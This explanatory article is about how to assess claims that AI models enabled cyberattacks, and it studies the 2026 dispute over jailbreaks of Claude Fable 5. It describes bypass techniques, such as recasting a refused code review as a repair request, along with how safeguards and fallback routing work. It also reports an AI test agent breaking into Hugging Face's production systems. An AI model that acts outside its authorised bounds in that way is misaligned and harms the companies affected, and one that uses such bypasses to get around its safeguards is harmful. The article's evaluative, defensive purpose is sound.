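# Evidence for claims that an AI model enabled a cyberattack capability

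## What a claim about an AI-enabled cyber capability has to show

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can read code, find flaws in it and write programs that exploit them. Both attackers and defenders want this help. Developers, researchers, governments and journalists often announce that somebody has "jailbroken" a model, that a model has found a security flaw, or that it made an attack possible. These announcements can have serious consequences. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards, and the model was offline for nearly three weeks, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

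Most announcements of an AI-enabled cyber capability make several claims, and evidence that settles one may not help settle the others. Distinguishing these claims requires some terms from AI and software security.

### How developers guard a model

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers usually use several, since each one fails some of the time. They train the model to refuse certain requests. They add classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan the user's requests or the model's answers and block those they classify as dangerous. They limit who can use the model. They also monitor past use for patterns of misuse.

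Anthropic uses all four on Fable 5. The limits on access are why the same underlying model has two names, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public. What the model can do is therefore a separate question from what a member of the public can get it to do.

Anthropic found that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, compared with a model that had only its built-in safety training. Classifiers can still miss harmful requests and block harmless ones, so developers choose to block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. This over-blocking is the safety margin, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. So a user who gets an answer to a request that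 is normally blocked has not necessarily obtained anything dangerous.

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few behaviours, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range with a single technique. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats every model as breakable in principle, and Anthropic likewise thinks it is probably impossible to make one fully robust. If they are right, knowing that a jailbreak exists is not very informative without knowing which behaviours it unblocks.

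### Flaws, CVE numbers and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. A bug that doesn't affect security is not a vulnerability. People also use the word for a jailbreak, which is a weakness in the defences around an AI model, as CNAS does when discussing Fable 5. Here it refers only to flaws in other software that the model examines or attacks.

Publicly known vulnerabilities get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Many organisations can issue one, often the software's maker but also research groups and firms that run bug bounties. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) sets a modest standard of proof. An issuer should have "reasonable evidence" that the vulnerability exists, and should assign a number anyway if it cannot reach a clear decision after an honest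 effort. Issuers can later mark a record as disputed, or reject it if there turns out to be no vulnerability. So "the model found twelve CVEs" shows only that twelve reports met this standard, not how serious the flaws are or whether anybody could use them. A flaw without a number may still be real, since issuers should not number flaws in products that were never publicly available.

An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that uses a vulnerability. A proof of concept is an exploit that only demonstrates the flaw, sometimes just by crashing the program, whereas an attacker usually wants control of the machine or the data on it. Triggering a flaw is therefore a different achievement from building a working exploit, which can be much harder. ExploitGym, a test for AI agents, gives each agent an input that triggers a flaw and asks for a working exploit. In the results collected in *Cyber-Capable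 AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 157 of 898 cases, and GPT-5.5 in 120. Newer models may well do better.

Showing that attackers have actually used a capability is a further step. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a listing requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Failed attempts also count, even against a decoy machine, but scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not.

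### Four claims and their evidence

A claim about an AI-enabled cyber capability can mean four different things. The first is that someone got past a safeguard, which concerns the developer's defences. The second is that a model can find or exploit a flaw, which concerns its ability and may be true of a model with no safeguards at all. The third is that one model can do this and others cannot, which requires a comparison between models. The fourth is that an attacker used a model in a real attack, which is a matter of historical fact and could be true of a mediocre model.

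The evidence for them forms a chain, though no single claim needs every link.

**This model produced the output.** When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so an answer received while using Fable 5 may not be Fable 5's work. What the person supplied also matters. Siddik cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which GPT-4, now an old model, exploited 87% of a set of critical, publicly known flaws when given their published descriptions, and 7% without them.

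**The developer meant to block it.** Only the developer's own rules can settle this, and they can be intricate enough to cause disputes. Anthropic bars Fable 5 from writing ransomware and blocks exploit development, but wants it to help fix known flaws. It sometimes allows the model to search for flaws that other tools can already find, but often blocks this as part of the safety margin. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the model's launch, and that Anthropic replied it was not a real one. The developer has a stake in such disputes. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complains that AI companies listen to reports but contest their severity. Gleave also has a stake, as head of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

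**The output is correct and works.** Models can write plausible code that fails when someone runs it, and a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. An outsider therefore should not assume that a jailbreak has spoiled a strong model's answer. But an answer that gets past the safeguards can still be wrong. If a model lists fifty suspected flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the three.

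**The technique works repeatedly and on other tasks.** One success may be luck, and a count of successes means little without the number of attempts. A prompt that works every time on one task can still fail every time on another.

**The same help was not available elsewhere.** "Elsewhere" includes published exploits, ordinary security tools and other AI models, including poorly guarded ones. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98 to 100% of attempts across every domain it tested. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same tests on four models. It broke the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each, but failed to break those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. An attacker has little reason to work on the best-defended model if a poorly defended one can perform the same task, but a test of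 safeguards cannot establish whether it can.

CISA's standard is sensible for the attack itself. A claim that the attacker used an AI model also needs evidence connecting the attacker's actions to the model.

| Evidence | Someone got past a safeguard | A model can find or exploit a flaw | This model can, others cannot | An attacker used a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This model produced the output | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
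| The developer meant to block it | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| The output is correct and works | Affects severity only | Needed | Needed | Needed if the model's help is said to have succeeded |
| It repeats and reaches other tasks | Needed for "reliable" or "universal" | Needed for more than a single case | Repetition needed | Not needed |
| The same help was not available elsewhere | Affects severity only | Not needed | Needed | Needed for "made possible" |
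| Someone used it | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

Saying that a model enabled an attack means that the attack would have failed, or been much harder, without the model's help. An attacker who used a model to tidy up code has used AI in an attack, but that alone doesn't show that the model enabled it. The claim requires both proof that the attacker used the model and a comparison with other tools.

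### An invented case: "model X wrote an exploit"

Suppose a security researcher posts that "model X wrote an exploit" for a widely used file-transfer program, with only a screenshot of some code as support. This establishes almost nothing, because the code might have come from another model or from the researcher.

The researcher then publishes the full log, which shows that model X did write the code, but on the ninth attempt and after the researcher had pasted in the vendor's notice describing the flaw. The claim is now better supported but narrower, because model X wrote code from a description of a flaw that someone else had discovered.

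A model has been jailbroken if the developer's rules forbid writing exploits and the model refused the plain request before answering a disguised one. If the researcher instead obtained a harmless test to confirm that a repair worked, and the classifier normally blocks such requests out of caution, the researcher has bypassed only the safety margin. If the rules allow the request, nobody bypassed anything. The code may still be dangerous, but in that case the developer's rules are too permissive, and looking for a clever prompt to block would not help.

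Next, an independent tester runs the code on their own machine against an unpatched copy of the program. If the code stops with an error, the claim of a bypass still holds, but the claim about ability does not. If it crashes the program, it is a proof of concept. Model X wrote an exploit in the sense most readers of the post will have assumed only if the code gives the tester control of the machine. Twenty more runs would then show whether the method is dependable or the first success was a fluke. Trying the same wording on other programs, or on a request for ransomware, would show how widely the jailbreak works.

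The tester then gives the vendor's notice to two older models, with the same tools and number of attempts but no jailbreak. Both write code equivalent to model X's. The researcher has therefore found a real weakness in model X's safeguards, but the jailbreak did not unlock a new capability. If the older models had failed and no public exploit had existed, the same log would have been evidence of a rare and worrying ability.

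A month later, a company finds from the records of one of its servers that an intruder ran the code there. The attack is real, but the intruder may have copied the code from the researcher's post without ever using model X. If investigators cannot link the intruder to either the model or the post, they can only guess what part AI played in the attack.

### Why these claims are hard to judge

Even when experts agree on exactly what a model produced, they can disagree about whether it should have produced it, because finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that a defender who finds a vulnerability can repair it before an attacker can use it. Security professionals also write exploits for their jobs, and break into networks with the owner's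 consent. Anthropic acknowledges that whether much of this work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is asking and with what authorisation, neither of which is visible in the resulting code.

Safeguards can also block defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for cyber capability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Siddik recounts that when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, they were blocked by safeguards that could not distinguish investigators from attackers. A prompt that got the staff past those safeguards would have counted as a jailbreak.

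The standard of comparison also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A model that finds it today adds nothing, because every scanner detects it. Ability that looks advanced now may be routine defensive practice later. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that developers have not agreed on how much extra help to an attacker counts as "significant", although many of their safety policies depend on that word or a similar one. Attempts at a common scale are recent. Anthropic proposed one in mid-2026 and the Forum proposed another that November, which Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared to the ratings already used for software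 flaws. Until one of these scales is widely adopted, a claim that a model can do what nothing else can needs a date and a list of the other tools tried.

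## The 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government acted on a claim that a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 had exposed hacking abilities beyond those of other public models. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could produce all the same results. The claim was based on a report by Amazon researchers, which neither Amazon nor the government has published. Outsiders know its contents only through Anthropic, unnamed officials and a couple of security experts, whose accounts differ on important points.

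### The release on June 9

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and Mythos 5 to selected partners the same day. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Both products run on the same underlying model, so Fable 5's safeguards were the only barrier to public use of those abilities.

The evidence that the safeguards worked came from red-teaming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers had attacked them for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, had found a more limited jailbreak. SiliconANGLE quoted a June 9 post by AISI's Xander Davies saying that the team had got malicious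 answers to single questions within a few hours and, after two more days, could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row as an agent. That sounds more worrying than anything in the public descriptions of Amazon's report, yet no official appears to have cited it as a reason for what followed.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified officials of the launch date several times and they had not objected. A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI that set up a voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the government before release. Sources quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first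 test case.

### Amazon's report

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and it offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. Within days of Fable 5's launch, Amazon's researchers found a way past one of the model's refusals. When it refused to review code for security problems, they asked it to repair the code instead, then turned its answers by hand into scripts that test the repairs. In *‘Fix this code’*, Kahn (2026) could not establish why Amazon was testing the safeguards.

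The fullest public description comes from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who read the report at Anthropic's request. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code whose flaws already had CVE numbers, and on new code in which they had planted flaws. The mixture matters because a model might recognise a published flaw from its training data, but it has to find a newly planted one by reading the code. Moussouris did not say how many flaws of each kind Fable 5 found, or how the three models compared.

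She believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report. But Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, also described its contents to the *Wall Street Journal*. According to GeekWire, he said Fable 5 had found bugs in at least four programs but the information was "still a long way from dangerous". Morris may have read the report himself or heard about it from someone else.

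Amazon told Anthropic first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the matter reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but also told Bessent that the cyber abilities of every leading company's models were a concern. If this account is right, Jassy's warning was much less specific to Fable 5 than the government's response. Axios reported that Amazon also shared the written report with officials that night.

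Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Fox Business went further and reported that five other companies had, like Amazon, found a way around the safeguards. The companies may have confirmed Amazon's finding independently, or they may only have heard about it. There is no way to tell without their names or results, so the calls add little to the evidence.

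Amazon has not said publicly how serious it thought the problem was. Its spokesperson told several outlets that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that the company does not share details of those discussions.

### The order of June 12

The two sides disagree about what the government asked for on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

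Even if the government gave no details, Anthropic already knew about the finding from Amazon. Axios reported that Anthropic executives argued with officials about it on Friday. They said that the technique was simple, that it worked on other models and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. The company seems to have judged the problem too small to justify withdrawing a product.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

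The letter contained no technical evidence. After Bloomberg published it on June 16, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that Commerce had relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia without explaining which of those uses the models made possible. In a statement that evening, Anthropic said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The company said it had also reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a written report that it believed, probably correctly, was the basis for the order.

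Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models. He did not say that CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before the order went out. CAISI would have had less than a day after Jassy's call to do so, although the government had tested the safeguards before launch.

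The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026) that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their discussions of the jailbreak and the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos. These accounts would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose approved users did not need a jailbreak. They would also mean that showing that the jailbreak was trivial addressed only part of the government's concern.

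### The administration's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defended the order on X the next day. *American Government Takes Down Claude*, by thezvi, quotes his post point by point. Sacks argued that Fable 5 was Mythos with guardrails, and that if the guardrails failed, people who should not have Mythos's abilities would get them. He said Anthropic was in no position to dismiss a way around the guardrails, because it had said publicly that Mythos was dangerous and needed regulation. According to Sacks, the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, and officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but Amodei refused.

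Amazon's warning deserved more attention than many of Anthropic's defenders gave it, because Amazon had billions of dollars riding on Anthropic and so had reason to keep quiet about a fault in its product. Anthropic called the fault minor, but it was also selling the product. On June 12 it was also hard to know how far the technique could go. If a simple change of request got past one refusal within days of launch, someone might have developed it into something worse by the following week, while the model was still open to the public.

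The weak step in the argument is from "a guardrail failed" to "the public now has Mythos", which would follow from a universal jailbreak but not from a narrow one. thezvi pointed out that if GPT-5.5 would give the same help, then by Sacks's reasoning it had the same fault, yet nobody had asked OpenAI to withdraw it. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That answers the objection only if the jailbreak unlocked Mythos-level abilities. Fox Business reported that the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's "full cyber abilities", but Anthropic, Moussouris and Morris all describe something far more modest, and the administration has publicly produced nothing to contradict them.

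Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Trump did not seem to share this complaint. A week after the order, he said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). Whether Anthropic was slow to respond has no bearing on how dangerous the jailbreak was.

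### Anthropic's case and the security experts

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic argued that the technique had found a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks would appear, and it planned to keep them narrow, make universal ones hard to develop, and catch misuse through monitoring, for which it stored customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic said that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if regulators applied the same standard to every developer. This argument is strong if no developer can prevent narrow jailbreaks, but it depends on the finding being as minor as Anthropic claimed. The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public, after investors had valued it at $965 billion.

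Moussouris is the closest to an independent witness. She helped create the bug bounty programmes of Microsoft and the Pentagon, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic chose her, but she told *The Atlantic*, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), that it was not paying her. According to Kahn, an unnamed official dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", which does not address her description of the report.

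In her view, the researchers had not bypassed a guardrail. Defenders need a model that can repair bugs, explain why the repairs matter and write tests to confirm that they work, and in her post she calls this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security. She concludes that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders.

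Her account of what happened is easier to accept than her conclusion that it was no bypass. By her own description, Fable 5 refused one request, then did closely related work when the researchers reworded the request. She may well be right that the model should help with repairs, but that is an argument about what Anthropic should allow, and Anthropic itself later called the technique a bypass. Kahn also points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws in somebody else's code.

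Moussouris also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised it, and about 100 security professionals had signed by June 15. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes the signatories as conceding that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good". They wrote that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do similar work. They also complained that Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that security workers had joked about them on launch day.

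The signatories use such models at work, so they are qualified to say what the models can generally do. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report when they signed, so they had little basis for judging Amazon's finding.

### The return of both models

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported plans for meetings with the Commerce Department, the CIA and the White House science adviser. By Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled, and it was unclear what would satisfy the government. Sacks had written that the controls would end once Anthropic fixed the problem, but Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts of officials insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible.

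On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department for the missing evidence. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, requested an explanation of the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order, and asked who had prepared them. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested all the models against one standard. They requested a reply by June 26 and offered to hear it in a classified session. Commerce does not appear to have answered publicly.

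On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he said he had considered "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach the wrong hands. Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5, which had more safeguards, presumably because the government could choose who used Mythos 5. The same day, two weeks after the order, CNAS described the severity of the jailbreak as still contested.

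Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 went back online on July 1. Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He did not say in the post whether the analysis had found the original jailbreak serious.

### What Anthropic added on June 30

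Anthropic published a second, more detailed account when the controls ended. It includes a fact that the June 12 statement left out.

| | June 12 account | June 30 account |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the finding | A "potential" narrow jailbreak | A bypass that reached one borderline behaviour |
| Flaws found | A small number, previously known and minor | "A number of" vulnerabilities |
| Exploit code | No mention | Fable 5 wrote it in one case |
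| Other models said to find the flaws | GPT-5.5 and unnamed others, with no bypass | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and unnamed others |
| Other models said to write the exploit | No mention | All eight tested |

The exploit code matters because Anthropic treats a request to find flaws as ambiguous, since a defender might make it, but a request to build a chain of exploits as clearly harmful. The June 12 statement did not mention the code, so anyone who read only that statement would have thought the dispute was entirely about finding and repairing bugs. Anthropic has not explained the omission. It may not have seen the code by then, or may have thought it too trivial to mention. The code may also be less sinister than "exploit" suggests, because a script that tests a repair often has to try to trigger the flaw. Moussouris's "test scripts" and Anthropic's "demonstration" could therefore be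 the same thing. Anthropic maintains that the technique yielded only routine defensive work, inside the safety margin.

Anthropic's main evidence comes from tests on other models. Anthropic reported that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. If Haiku 4.5 can write the exploit code, the task probably doesn't require Mythos-level skill.

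Anthropic did not publish the prompts, the code under test, the number of runs or the success rates, so others cannot check this. The word "could" would be accurate even if a model had succeeded only once. Anthropic also did not say how much help each model received. It named Haiku 4.5 among the models that wrote the exploit but not among those that found the flaws, so the testers may have given Haiku the flaw's location. Even a perfect replication would not fully settle how much the jailbreak added to an attacker's abilities.

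Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give too little information to help an attacker. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would hurt defenders, and to that extent she was right. She seems to have been wrong that nobody could block the behaviour, at least for this technique. The 99% figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks variations on it.

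Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have said so itself. Kessler had also named CAISI when asked who assessed the risks behind the order, so both sides cite CAISI, whose findings are not public. Their claims do not necessarily conflict, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a weakness worth fixing.

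### Which links the record supports

The best-supported link in the chain of evidence is that Fable 5 produced the output. Anthropic did not deny this, though it would have preferred to, and Moussouris read the report the same way. It remains unclear how much of the work on the test scripts the researchers did by hand.

The record also supports the claim of a bypass, in the limited sense that Fable 5 helped with something its safeguards normally block. It is less certain that the output was correct. The researchers knew the flaws in advance and could check the model's answers, and Anthropic accepts that the vulnerabilities were real. But no outsider has reported running the exploit code, so its effect could be anything from crashing a program to taking control of a machine.

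Bugs in at least four programs suggest that the technique worked more than once, but there is no public success rate and no sign that it unblocked other kinds of attack. The only publicly described tests of whether the same help was available elsewhere are Anthropic's, and their results count against the government's claim that Fable 5 was special. Anthropic is an interested party, and the tests lack the details needed to repeat them, but the government has not published its own comparison. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker used the technique.

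## Showing that a safeguard was bypassed

On June 10, a day after Fable 5's launch and two days before the export controls, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. Pliny is well known for jailbreaking AI systems. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, and posted several screenshots as support. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It also said that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but had not disabled the classifiers.

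These objections match the three things a jailbreak report has to show: that the named model wrote the answer, that its safeguards were meant to block that answer, and that the answer gives real help with something harmful.

### Which model answered

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback, its term for passing a blocked request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The share must be far higher among people testing the safeguards, since they send the requests that the classifiers are meant to detect.

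If Opus 4.8 wrote the answer, Fable 5's classifiers probably worked. The user may still have jailbroken Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards, but that is a less alarming claim. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers keep routing the work to Opus 4.8.

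When Anthropic's apps switch a conversation to Opus, they show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A cropped screenshot can leave out both. After the switch, the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back, so Opus may answer later questions that no classifier would have blocked.

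The programming interface (API) that developers use to connect their own software to Fable 5 works differently from the apps. At launch, a blocked API request returned only a refusal unless the developer had set up a retry on another model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A retry leaves more detailed records than anything in the apps. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a field that names the model that answered, a marker where one model took over from another, and a log of every attempt.

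The marker alone is not enough to establish which model wrote an answer. After a fallback, the API can send later turns of the conversation directly to the weaker model for about an hour, and those turns have no marker because no classifier blocked them. A classifier can also interrupt an answer partway through. If the software displays text as the model writes it, Opus 4.8 then continues from what Fable 5 had already written, so a single answer contains text from both models.

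When users asked for help developing advanced AI models, one safeguard could initially make the answer worse without telling them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that Anthropic dropped this approach late on June 10 after a backlash. WinBuzzer (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that such requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as cyber requests already did. The hidden safeguard therefore does not explain Pliny's cyber examples. But anyone who tested the model on AI development that week would need the date of each answer to interpret it.

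A report that settles which model answered would include:

- the exact model version, because Anthropic changed the safeguards between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1
- the date and time, because Anthropic also changes the classifiers on models already in use, as it did when Fable 5 returned on July 1
- the app or API, its settings, and any special access the account had, because Anthropic relaxes some safeguards for approved security workers
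- the full transcript, with failed attempts and any files or web pages the model read, since the classifiers check those too
- every block notice and, for the API, the raw responses with the model's name and the log of attempts

Someone could forge all of this. Anthropic can check it against its own records, which is presumably how it concluded that some of Pliny's outputs came from elsewhere. Pliny also described using several AI agents together, which makes it harder to track which model wrote what. But in the reply SecurityWeek reported, Anthropic did not identify which outputs came from elsewhere. Anthropic deletes nearly all Fable 5 traffic after 30 days, so by mid-July even the company may have been unable to check again. The public has Pliny's screenshots and Anthropic's denial, which are not enough to settle the dispute.

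### What the safeguards were meant to block

Even a genuine Fable 5 answer about hacking may be one that Anthropic was willing to allow. When Pliny posted, outsiders had only the broader descriptions in the launch announcement. After the model returned in July, Anthropic published a detailed list, in four categories, of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
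|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; hiding from security software; moving stolen data out of a network; sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; penetration testing (breaking into a system to test it); gaining extra privileges on a machine; finding vulnerabilities that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted people |
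| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; testing encryption protocols for research; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding; fixing simple or known flaws; debugging; analysing logs; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, though the safety margin catches some by mistake |

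Anthropic prohibits certain uses because they help attackers much more than defenders, not because they are always criminal. Evading security software is prohibited, for example, though defenders regularly practise it. High-risk dual use is legitimate when the system's owner has consented, but Fable 5's safeguards apply even with that consent. A penetration tester who persuades the model to write an exploit for a consenting client has therefore bypassed a safeguard, even though nobody was harmed.

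In the lower two categories, a bypass can be harmless for another reason. Suppose an engineer finds malware on an office computer and asks Fable 5 to explain how it works. This kind of help is on the benign list, but the classifier blocks the request because it looks alarming. The engineer rewords the request and gets the explanation. The classifier has failed, because it let through a request it had just blocked, but the engineer has received only help that Anthropic would have preferred to give. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and it also uses the term for some bypasses that reach ambiguous requests. On June 30 it said that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far, including Amazon's, was minor.

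Anthropic adjusts the safety margin. It chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, but it also reduced the number of mistaken blocks below the level at Fable 5's launch. The same wording could therefore be a bypass on one version and a permitted request on another.

To show that a reworded request bypassed a classifier, a tester first has to show that the classifier blocks the plain request. If the plain request also gets an answer, the rewording made no difference. Either the rules allow the request or the safeguards miss it even when it is undisguised, which would be worse than a jailbreak. A block notice doesn't prove that the request was dangerous either, since Anthropic's documentation warns that harmless security work can trigger the cyber classifier.

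The tester also has to say whether the model's own refusals or the classifiers failed, because the classifiers keep checking after the model has agreed to help. The tester can tell which from API records, where a classifier's block has a special status and a category such as "cyber", while the model's own refusal is ordinary text. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models. Anthropic was conceding that one safeguard failed, though not the one it relies on most for dangerous requests.

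Some of Pliny's material had little to do with the new classifiers. Anthropic's launch list of the subjects they cover did not include psychological manipulation, for example. Pliny also published what they said was Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* notes that Anthropic had not confirmed it was genuine. Even a genuine prompt would be little evidence of a bypass, because Anthropic says it doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompts, and publishes them itself.

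A transcript alone cannot show whether a model did "high-uplift vulnerability finding", an entry in Anthropic's high-risk category that means discovering flaws other widely available models cannot easily find. Someone has to run those other models as well. If Fable 5 finds a flaw in a web server and several public models also find it, the help is low-risk dual use and Anthropic considers it beneficial, but if none of them can find it, the same conversation contains something Anthropic meant to block.

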